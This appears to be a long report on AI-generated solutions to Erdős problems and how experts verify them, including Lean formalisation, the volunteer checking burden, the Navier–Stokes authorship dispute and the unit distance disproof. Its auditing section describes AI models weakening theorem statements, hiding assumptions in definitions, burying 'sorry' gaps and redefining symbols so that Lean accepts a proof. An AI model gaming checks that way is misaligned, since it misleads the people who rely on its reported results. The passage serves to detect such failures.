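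*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two research papers, covering Problems 164, 1051, 1196 and 1217, with no "sorry" placeholders remaining. The work involved 258 lemmas and theorems and about 27,000 lines of Lean. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Translating a proof into Lean can settle disputes like the one over Problem 1051. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because an important step said only that "standard comparison theorems" implied the result. They argued and never agreed, so Feng and colleagues published a different solution. In Lean, someone would have to supply the comparison theorem, which would settle the argument over that step.

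By 17 October 2026, *Erdős problems in the AI era* counted 318 Erdős problems with a solution in Lean and 576 resolved problems in all. At least 258 resolved problems therefore had no Lean solution on record.

In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician turned writer David Bessis dismisses autoformalisation, at least as certain companies practise it, as "AI slop". He says people often can't follow the Lean code, so they lose the insight that a proof normally gives them. François Charton of Axiom Math, which sells such tools, replies that the translation can also run the other way, from a Lean proof to a sketch that people can read, though neither he nor Bessis doubts that the code verifies.

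Lean's kernel rejects a proof that an AI system has garbled in translation, but if the system garbles the statement, the kernel may well accept a proof of the garbled version. A model pushed to finish can also make the statement easier to prove. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) calls this the most common way for autoformalisation to fail. Its instructions to the AI system say that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", and forbid weakening a conclusion or choosing definitions that make the goal empty.

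### Auditing a machine-written proof

Lean's kernel checks the proof, so an auditor can start with the statement of the final theorem. The human checkers in *M2F* (2026), a system that formalises whole textbooks, compared the variables, hypotheses and conclusion of each Lean statement with the source passage. They found nothing to correct in the textbook statements they audited, compared with 14 unfaithful statements out of 100 in Formal Conjectures. Part of the difference is probably that textbooks usually spell out their hypotheses, but the system's developers were also auditing their own product.

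The auditor also has to read the definitions. Under the faulty definition of "HasOddCoeffs" in the table, no polynomial has the property, so any claim about all such polynomials is true. A theorem that uses this name, which comes from Formal Conjectures, would still look reasonable to someone who hadn't read the definition. The quickest safeguard is to ask for one example that satisfies every hypothesis of the theorem. If nobody can give one, the theorem may be true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

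Extra hypotheses are another common problem. A model that can't prove a difficult lemma may assume it, which changes the theorem from "B is true" to "if A is true, then B is true". The assumption may be hidden in a definition with a harmless name. "Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE" (2026), on formalising a result in quantum computing, describes an audit that looks for hidden assumptions by searching the code for words like "bridge", "residual", "package" and "assumptions". The audit has a separate category for legitimate additions, such as a condition the original author took for granted.

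The next step is to run `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, which lists every axiom the proof depends on. The list should contain nothing beyond the three standard axioms. Searching the main file for "sorry" isn't enough because, as *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out, a project can compile while its central theorem relies on a lemma that relies on another lemma with a "sorry" in it. The command catches this because it lists sorryAx even when the "sorry" is several lemmas away from the theorem.

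An AI system can also change the code around a theorem, even if nobody designed it to cheat. If a file redefines a symbol before stating the theorem, the theorem may look identical to the original but mean something else. The tools Comparator and SafeVerify guard against this by checking the proof against a separate, trusted copy of the statement. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation accepts a solution only if it passes Comparator, but doesn't require the code to be readable.

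When the audit finds an unfaithful statement, its proof has to be removed, even if that makes the project look less complete. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) makes this a rule. It counts a faithful statement as progress even if a "sorry" marks a gap in the proof, but requires a proved, unfaithful statement to be undone along with everything that depends on it. Measuring progress by the number of remaining gaps would reward keeping the unfaithful proof.

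AI can help compare a Lean statement with its source, but unlike Lean, it might be persuaded to accept a mismatch. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* limits the damage by having a language model judge only whether the Lean statement matches the source paper, while an ordinary program determines whether the proof is complete. The model may wrongly call a statement faithful, but that error can't make an incomplete proof pass the program's check.

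The last check, whether the literature already settles the problem, takes place outside Lean. Formal Conjectures drew a random sample of 100 open statements for its first benchmark and has since reclassified 17 of them as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, and one follows from a result on a related conjecture. The other three had already been settled in the literature when the sample was drawn.

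## Who does the checking, and how much work is it?

Most of the people who check AI-generated answers to Erdős problems are volunteers. Bloom keeps the catalogue, decides when to mark a problem solved, and works out the most sensible version of any problem that Erdős stated unclearly. Much of the reading happens in the comments. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that Sothanaphan, the software engineer, was the forum's most prolific participant, followed by Bloom and Tao, with van Doorn, the customer-service worker, in fourth place. KoishiChan looks for old papers, and Alexeev works on Lean proofs.

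Tao was recruiting volunteers to write Lean before anyone posted AI-generated proofs of Erdős problems. Hartnett traces Tao's interest to the Polymath Project, which from 2009 invited anyone to help solve a problem in the comments of a blog. Every extra participant could introduce a mistake, so a moderator had to check everything, which limited the size of a collaboration. In November 2023 Tao tried again with a proof that he and three colleagues had just finished. He split it into pieces of about five lines for volunteers to claim, and Lean checked the results. One volunteer finished a task 46 minutes after Tao posted it. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib initiative, pointed out that the project had attracted so much help because it was high-profile, and that nobody knew how much such work would count when young mathematicians applied for jobs. Someone who formalises an obscure Erdős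 problem can expect less help and probably no more credit.

People who can't judge their own results have to find somebody who can. Price relies on Barreto to help him find mathematicians able and willing to check his. This can turn into collaboration. Price and Barreto co-wrote a May 2026 paper that resolves Problem 1196 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University and others.

OpenAI has had the same difficulty, despite having far more money. In February 2026 it acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether its First Proof answers were correct without expert review. In May it e-mailed the mathematician Will Sawin about its model's unit distance proof. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, the message reached him late on a Friday or early on a Saturday, and he thought about it all weekend. By Monday he had decided to write a paper improving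 the result.

### Tao's approval

Journalists can't usually check a proof either, and in January 2026 they relied heavily on Tao. The Decoder, for example, headlined one article "Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem". For readers who couldn't follow the mathematics, his name was probably the main reason to believe the news.

Tao was more cautious than the headlines, as the caveats on his wiki show. He advised Google DeepMind's team to be open about its failures, and Feng and colleagues say his advice is why they emphasised how many of Aletheia's answers were wrong. They add that people who claim AI is "accelerating" science tend to count the hours it saves but not the hours humans spend checking its output, fixing subtle errors and looking for unacknowledged sources.

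By August, Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problem community, in Quanta Magazine's words, "to focus on getting work done". The article doesn't quote him on the decision.

### Four kinds of work

Checking a claimed solution can involve finding errors, settling what the problem means, searching the literature and rewriting the proof, and few people are good at all four.

Anyone looking for errors can stop at the first one that can't be repaired. Most of the 200 gradable answers in DeepMind's survey were wrong, so this saved the team a lot of reading. Checkers can't stop early on answers with no fatal error, and only those answers raise the questions of meaning and novelty.

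The team found these later checks harder than checking correctness. Any error must be in the proof or the papers it cites, but an earlier solution could be in any paper from the past century, perhaps in another language and under another name. A failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Someone who can follow the proof may also be the wrong person to search, because the earlier solution may come from a different field.

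It is difficult to check whether a proof solves the problem Erdős intended, because a correct proof of the wrong statement contains nothing that looks wrong. Someone has to read his other papers on the problem, or ask a specialist who remembers them, to discover that he left out a condition. The team also had to work out which sense of a technical term each proof used.

As a last step, Feng and colleagues rewrote every solution they published, because Aletheia's answers were far wordier than journal papers. They corrected small inaccuracies and combined the references, but did not change the central logic. They believe people should write all mathematics papers, even when the AI-generated content is entirely correct, because an author is responsible for the attributions as well as the argument.

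### Hours per accepted result

Wrong answers take time to check too, so the checking time per accepted result is the hours spent on each candidate divided by the share of candidates that survive. In DeepMind's survey, 13 of 200 survived, or 6.5%. If each candidate took 10 hours to check, all 200 would take 2,000 hours. That is about 154 hours per accepted result, or nearly four weeks of full-time work.

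The table uses DeepMind's numbers of answers and invented numbers of hours to compare different ways of organising the work:

| Who reads what | Total hours | Hours per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| People read all 700 answers | 700 × 10 = 7,000 | 538 |
| An AI verifier rejects most answers, and people read the rest | 200 × 10 = 2,000 | 154 |
| As above, but people skim the 200 and experts study only 27 | 200 × 2 + 27 × 20 = 940 | 72 |
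| People read only answers with a Lean proof | 63 × 6 = 378 | 29 |

AI screening saves work by raising the share of answers that survive checking. The first row is accurate only if the verifier rejected no good answers. If it did reject some, reading everything would have produced more results, and the saving in work would be smaller than it looks.

Lean changes both numbers in the division. It removes the 137 flawed answers, which raises the surviving share from 6.5% to about 21%, and it removes the hours spent looking for errors. I have assumed that looking for errors takes four of the ten hours, and that all 63 valid proofs could be translated into Lean, which is optimistic given the gaps in Mathlib.

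About four-fifths of the remaining hours would then be spent on the 50 correct answers to questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Experts could prevent this by fixing the formal statements in advance. At half an hour each, 700 statements would take 350 hours, slightly more than the 300 hours it would save. But the work needs doing only once, because the next team to try the problems could reuse the statements.

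The work per result also depends on what counts as a result. Only five of the 13 seemed new, so at 10 hours per candidate, checking took 400 hours per new result.

With better models, each accepted result takes less checking time. For example, if seven out of ten answers were correct and each answer took 10 hours to check, checkers would spend about 14 hours per correct proof. But total checking time also depends on the number and length of the answers people post, and both have grown.

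### More papers than readers

The 100- to 200-page papers that Bloom complained about often come from people who can't verify them. He told Quanta Magazine that these people "like to move fast", ask their AI system to check its own work, and let the paper keep growing. Anyone who wants to check the result must then read all of it or guess which ten pages matter.

The same thing is happening across mathematics. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) reports that the number of mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, an increase of 56%. Jin and colleagues found that the share disclosing a substantive use of AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in the first 20 days of August. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase in papers, but Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, thinks he could now produce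 two papers a day on minor problems in his own field, reading each carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle.

The number of qualified referees hasn't risen to match. Craven expects it to fall in practice, because editors won't want to ask people known mainly for AI-generated papers and will send more requests to everyone else. Refereeing also depends on an informal exchange in which mathematicians review other people's papers because other people review theirs, and an AI system that produces papers doesn't review any in return.

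On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. If each took 10 hours to check, one person would need 7,220 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and no one person would know enough to check them all. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that more than three dozen mathematicians described their reactions to The Verge, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal".

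OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A single sign error led to all three withdrawals because it invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. When a model builds one paper on another, a reader of the later paper may have to check the earlier one too.

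Of the 719 manuscripts left, about 42% had their main result formalised in Lean. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI warned of possible problems in some of the results without a Lean version. OpenAI promised to correct any problems quickly, keep every earlier version public, and fund workshops and conferences on AI-generated results. It also said it would improve the citations and exposition in future releases.

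Most of the papers were still unverified five weeks later, according to MathHelm (2026), a new discussion forum for AI-generated mathematics. The forum's founders are all researchers, and each felt able to assess only a small part of the collection. They wrote that mathematicians have "no obligation to check AI-generated papers".

### The offer to Tristan Buckmaster

A dispute in September 2026 over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, showed how much work can remain after Lean has accepted a proof. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

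OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 5 September, after about 88 hours, agents running on an internal model proved that a singularity can develop in a fluid under a smooth external force. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean. OpenAI then approached Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge of Anthropic, because rumours had led it to believe they had solved the same problem. They had solved a related one, about fluids without viscosity.

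Both sides say that OpenAI invited Buckmaster to write up its proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who approached him, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, both described a rewrite with Buckmaster as lead author. Buckmaster, who declined, says the offer was for him to be the sole author and to acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found the proof.

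Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck had twice said he wanted Alpöge "removed from authorship". Bubeck replied that he had never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work, but thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. The conversations were private, and The Next Web hadn't verified either account.

On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) raised a different objection, that the offer would either give the proof unearned credibility by putting a respected mathematician's name on it, or leave Buckmaster to do all the work of digesting it. Turning more than 100 pages of LLM output into a proper article is "a monumental and thankless effort", theHigherGeometer argued, and OpenAI's own employees should do it.

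OpenAI presented the offer as generous. Bubeck's first message promised Alpöge and Buckmaster all the academic credit, and Altman said the company had offered to suggest that they receive the prize. Being lead author on a solution to a Millennium problem would have been a real reward. But Bubeck also said that nobody on OpenAI's team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, as an argument that the team couldn't have contributed much to the mathematics. That lack of expertise also left the team poorly placed to explain the proof to specialists, so whoever accepted the offer would have had to do most of the explaining.

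Buckmaster and Alpöge verified their own LLM-generated proof in Lean on 22 August, then spent about two weeks working around the clock to understand it and make it readable. When they released it, Buckmaster called one of the write-ups "AI slop" and apologised, saying that outside pressure had forced them to publish too soon.

Tao feared that the episode would make mathematicians stop sharing promising ideas. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, he said that even a rumour about somebody's research can now set off a huge AI effort to finish the problem first. Less sharing would hurt Bloom's forum in particular, because people there post half-finished arguments so that strangers can find the mistakes.

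### Who stopped and who gained

Noga Alon, whose proof about error-correcting codes GPT-5 had reproduced without credit, estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but he has stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. Tao's reported reason was lack of time, but Alon seems to have lost interest in the problems themselves.

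Alon also observed that several first-rate mathematicians have left universities for AI companies, partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced his move to OpenAI on the day he received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. These moves give the companies better judges of their own proofs but leave fewer experts with no stake in the outcome.

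Van Doorn enjoys this work. He told Quanta Magazine that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas weren't his. When an LLM gives him an idea, he works at it until he understands it, then turns it into a proof that he says is simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. He said Bloom's website has "honestly changed my life". He used to struggle with mathematics alone in his room, and now people write to ask whether he would like to think about a problem with them.

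This is much the same work that theHigherGeometer called thankless, but van Doorn chooses which ideas to work on, and nobody is waiting for him to certify a hundred pages.

### AI reviewers

If there aren't enough human readers, AI systems could do more of the reviewing. DeepMind's verifier saved its team from checking 488 of 700 answers, and OSVerify caught an error that three leading AI systems had missed. AI has also helped with the literature search, which DeepMind's experts found laborious. For example, GPT-5 found the ten published solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

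AI reviewers are more useful for finding faults than for approving proofs. If one objects to a specific step, a person can often confirm or dismiss the objection fairly quickly. If it approves the proof, a person still has to check the whole thing, because approvals can be unreliable. DeepMind's verifier approved far more wrong answers than right ones.

Catching more errors with AI would also leave people with much of the work. Suppose a second AI reviewer had caught half of DeepMind's 137 flawed answers without rejecting any good ones. At 10 hours per candidate, the checking time per accepted result would have fallen from 154 hours to about 101. If the reviewer had caught every flawed answer, the time would still have been about 48 hours, because people would have had to check the 50 valid answers to the wrong questions.

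So far, mathematicians seem to use AI more for producing proofs than for checking them. Jin and colleagues found 1,225 papers that disclosed using it to construct proofs and 427 that disclosed using it for formalisation or verification. Papers disclosing its use for proofs rose from 50 in March to 445 in the first 20 days of August, while those disclosing its use for formalisation or verification rose from 23 to 164.

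OpenAI's release of ten advances in August 2026 combined AI review with Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that one file lists the release's twelve main results, with the name of each Lean theorem and the axioms it uses. Someone checking the translation into Lean can start with these twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed the work but human peer review had not begun.

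## What persuaded experts to accept the strongest AI results on Erdős problems?

In spring 2026, leading mathematicians read two AI-generated solutions closely and accepted both within weeks. An amateur got one from ChatGPT, and it settled Problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the other, which disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's favourite problems.

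### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. For example, {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but {2, 5, 9, 20} isn't, because 2 divides 20. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. The set of all primes scores about 1.637, and Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher.

Problem 1196, which dates from 1966, is about primitive sets whose members are all large. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest member grows. The limit can't be lower than 1, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors (counting repeats) form a primitive set whose score approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman had proved that the limit is at most about 1.399 but couldn't lower that bound further.

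Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, knew none of this when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon. He told Scientific American that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution". He sent the solution to Barreto, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts.

Lichtman said that ChatGPT's raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. But he also called the argument a "Book Proof", according to Physics World, after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. This is the reverse of the usual worry about AI-generated proofs, which is that good writing hides a bad argument.

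The argument relies on random chains of numbers. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives one version, in which a chain starts at 1 and grows by multiplying by a randomly chosen prime or prime power at each step, as in 1, 3, 6, 24. Each number divides all the later ones, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of hitting each member therefore add up to at most 1. With the right odds at each step, the chain hits a large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), which is what n contributes to Erdős's score, so a primitive set of large numbers can score only slightly more than 1.

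The probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes, which splits log n among the prime powers that divide n. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 get log 2 each and 3 gets log 3, for a total of log 12. A chain going down from 12 therefore divides by 2, 4 or 3 with probabilities of about 28%, 28% and 44%. The upward chain is the same process in reverse.

Much of the earlier work had implicitly used a chain that always removes the largest prime factor, so that 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. With that chain, the same argument gives a limit of only about 1.78. It could not have reached 1 by itself, because it also applies to a wider class of sets for which that limit is the best possible. This may be what Tao meant when he told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

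Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Barreto had the proof formalised with software from the start-up Math Inc. Tao and Lichtman shortened it, and others found further proofs of the same theorem. A Lean proof and several independent arguments make a hidden mistake very unlikely.

The resulting paper has eight authors, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao. It uses the same method to prove Problem 1217, another conjecture from 1966, and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. It also proves a revised version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long seen as a master theorem for the subject. A disclosure at the end lists which model helped with which result. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proofs of Problems 1196 and 1217 on its own, while people contributed important ideas to the new proof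 of Lichtman's theorem. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs.

Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, told Castelvecchi that this one was "reasonably interesting". Tao said it was too early to judge its long-term significance.

### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly 1 unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Nine points spaced 1 unit apart give 8 such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates.

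Bigger grids do better with closer spacing, because some diagonals then have length 1 as well. If the spacing is 1/5, then going 3 steps across and 4 steps up takes you exactly 1 unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². The table shows the effect on a 16-by-16 grid, which has 256 points:

| Spacing | Points 1 unit away from each point in an endless grid | Pairs in the 16-by-16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
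| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

The last row uses the fact that 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². It gives fewer pairs than the row above because many of the 16 neighbours fall outside such a small grid, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains.

In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing has at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The term added to 1 in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

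On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, its construction has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ, but Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, soon showed that the exponent can be 1.014. At that exponent, adding 100 digits to n multiplies the guaranteed number of pairs per point by only about 26. This still refutes the conjecture, because the exponent does not approach 1 as n grows.

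Erdős's grid has many pairs of points the same distance apart because of the way some primes factor. If you treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying 2 + i by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by the other gives 8 − i. Both points are √65 from zero. Each extra prime of this kind doubles the number of points at the same distance from zero. But it also makes that distance larger, so the grid needs more points, which nearly cancels the gain.

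OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field is made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions, and its degree is its number of dimensions. The numbers a + bi belong to a field of degree 2, in which the prime 101 splits into one pair of factors. In a suitable field of degree 2f, it splits into f pairs. The number of choices and the number of points n then both grow exponentially with f, so the number of unit distances per point can grow like a fixed power of n.

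The argument faces two obstacles. The first is that a choice of factors may give only an "ideal", which behaves like a number in factorisation but needn't correspond to one. Ideals fall into classes, and the argument yields enough actual numbers only if there aren't too many classes. The second is that the points of the new grid could be too sparse. Both obstacles are manageable if a quantity called the discriminant grows at most exponentially with the field's degree. The Golod–Shafarevich theorem provides an infinite sequence of fields with this property, called an infinite class field tower, and number theorists already knew how to make chosen primes split in every field of such a tower.

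The points now form a regular grid in 2f dimensions, and the final step flattens it onto the plane by keeping one complex coordinate of each point. The model used fields in which any number of length 1 in that coordinate also has length 1 in all the others. A unit step from a point well inside the chosen region therefore lands on another point in the region, and the two are exactly 1 apart in the plane.

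### The companion paper

OpenAI released the proof together with *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine mathematicians. The paper contains a complete proof that they had checked themselves, followed by a commentary from each of them.

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI checked the model's proof first, then asked Litt to check it because he knew the theory of class field towers. Litt wrote that it didn't take him long to convince himself the proof was correct. Sawin knew the number theory well enough to start improving the argument.

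The model's proof used many primes and had to balance their number against the size of the discriminant. Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if you use high powers of its factors, and the companion paper uses 101 as an example. The model used fields whose degrees are powers of 3, and Wang suggested powers of 2 instead. An edited record of the model's reasoning includes a reference to possible "nuisances" with powers of 2, but the mathematicians found these powers slightly easier to work with. The simplified proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to disprove the conjecture.

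Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, wrote that if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". This was the most quoted remark in the paper, but Gowers also wrote that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. His endorsement is good evidence that the result matters, but the evidence that it is correct comes from people like Litt and Sawin.

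Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians' work would soon be over, and was relieved to learn the next day that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. To make this more precise, he asked how many hints an expert would need to find the argument. The expert might need to be told to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspected that this list was fairly short, and that an expert would have needed more hints to find the 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture about the number of different distances between points.

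Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using number fields of bounded degree, and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often don't work. There are also many choices to get right, including the size of the primes and the size of the region. He called the finished construction "intimidating", even for somebody who knows what is going on, and said he would accept it for any journal. He was explaining why people hadn't found the proof, whereas Yang-Hui He's joke is about intimidation making people accept a proof they haven't followed.

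Sawin gives a more technical reason. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take more and more points from it. Whichever field you pick, you get essentially Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of different fields would do better.

### The sum-product conjecture

Within days, mathematicians were using related ideas on other problems. The best-known result concerns the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős published in 1976. The conjecture is about how many different sums and products can be made from two members of a set of numbers, where the two may be the same. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Four numbers can give at most 10 of either. Sets with few sums tend to have many products, and vice versa. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the larger of the two counts is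 at least n raised to a power that approaches 2 as n grows.

In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed arbitrarily large sets for which both counts are at most n^(2 − c), where c is a fixed positive number that they estimate can be at least 0.00000087. Their sets combine a grid of numbers, which limits the number of sums, with numbers whose structure limits the number of products. As in the unit distance construction, the degree of the number field grows with the set. The construction does not disprove the conjecture for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

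The unit distance result had inspired them to look at the conjecture again, but they found almost all of the proof themselves. They discussed ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro early on, and it suggested one short lemma, which replaced a more complicated result.

In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that this type of construction can't produce a counterexample within any single number field. Letting the degree grow is therefore essential, and Alon and colleagues single out that step as a novel ingredient of the AI's argument.

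AI contributed more to *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), a July paper that also uses number fields to study another geometric question. Its acknowledgments credit GPT-5.6 Pro with the "decisive new idea", which improved an exponent from 4/5 to the best possible value, 2/3.

These results helped confirm that the idea behind the unit distance proof was fruitful, but they came too late to explain why the nine mathematicians accepted the proof. Not all of them test whether it is correct, either. The sum-product proof doesn't rely on the unit distance theorem and would stand even if the unit distance proof had a gap. Sawin's improved bound is a better test because he had to work through every step again to get an explicit exponent.

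### What the minor solutions lacked

Experts had checked some of the minor solutions just as thoroughly. The solution to Problem 728 had a Lean proof from the start, and Sothanaphan soon had ChatGPT write it up in readable form. The unit distance counterexample had no complete Lean proof until five weeks after the announcement. So although acceptance requires careful checking, that checking doesn't explain why the unit distance result impressed mathematicians so much more.

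The unit distance result stood out partly for its mathematical idea. The proof for Problem 728 used a mostly familiar method, and Bloom rated Problem 124 as competition level. Litt wrote that the unit distance result was the first autonomously produced AI result he found exciting "in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator".

Bloom's praise was more qualified. He asks whether mathematicians have learned something new about the problem from an AI-generated proof, and his answer here was "a moderated yes". The counterexample showed that number theory is much more relevant to this kind of geometry than people had suspected. But it didn't introduce the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

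Both of the stronger results also concerned problems that capable people had tried to solve. Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had worked on the unit distance problem, and Lichtman had tried to solve Problem 1196. These attempts make it much less likely that an old paper contains a forgotten solution. By contrast, a sensible statement of Problem 728 had existed for only a few months.

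The method for Problem 1196 also settled other conjectures posed decades earlier. Mathematicians later generalised one of the minor solutions, Aletheia's solution to Problem 1051, but settling other conjectures is stronger evidence of a useful idea than a more general version of the same result.

Length also mattered. Wang wrote that checking the unit distance proof had gone relatively smoothly because a complete argument fits in a few pages. He thought people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer. A correct and equally important proof of 150 pages might therefore have been accepted much more slowly.

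### OpenAI's control of the evidence

Anyone can check the published proof of the unit distance result, but OpenAI controlled most of the information about how its model had found it. When Scientific American reported the result, outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not the original output. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Arul Shankar's remark that the proof was "quite well written up" is therefore little evidence of how well the model writes. For Problem 1196, by contrast, the paper links to the ChatGPT conversation, and any ChatGPT Pro subscriber could use the model.

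The secrecy has little bearing on whether the counterexample is correct, but it means outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's claim that the model worked autonomously. The claim has some indirect support. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. But even a small hint can help a lot. Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture, so being told to look for a counterexample would have changed his whole approach.

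OpenAI said it had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but not how many it had tried or how often the model had produced a wrong proof. This reporting bias is common in announcements about AI and mathematics. OpenAI later tested how reliably the model could solve the unit distance problem. Understanding AI reads the company's chart as showing success in about half of the attempts at the largest computing budget, so the solution was not a rare fluke. The test doesn't show how often the model is wrong about other problems, because OpenAI chose this one after the model had solved it.

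Melanie Matchett Wood raised this objection in the companion paper. She pointed out that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have announced proofs that turned out to be wrong. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians aren't prepared for this.

She also objected that the AI's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, for example, had used a similar pigeonhole argument, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers of fields with infinitely many split primes. She told Scientific American that it would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew those results to leave them out. The reviewers had to do part of the author's job by supplying the missing history in the companion paper.

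OpenAI also chose the reviewers, and it approached them only once its own staff believed the proof was correct. According to Scientific American, the reviewers wrote their commentaries without the company's direct involvement. One of them, Bloom, had publicly criticised the company's earlier claims about Erdős problems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*. But another, Tsimerman, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this affected his review, but readers in May couldn't have taken it into account.

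The choice of reviewers matters more for opinions about the result's importance than for its correctness. Nine other reviewers might have been less enthusiastic, but they would have had the same few pages to check. Alexeev, who produced the Lean version in June, gives OpenAI as his address on the Problem 1196 paper, but Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it.

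## What do journals, archives and mathematical societies ask of AI-written proofs?

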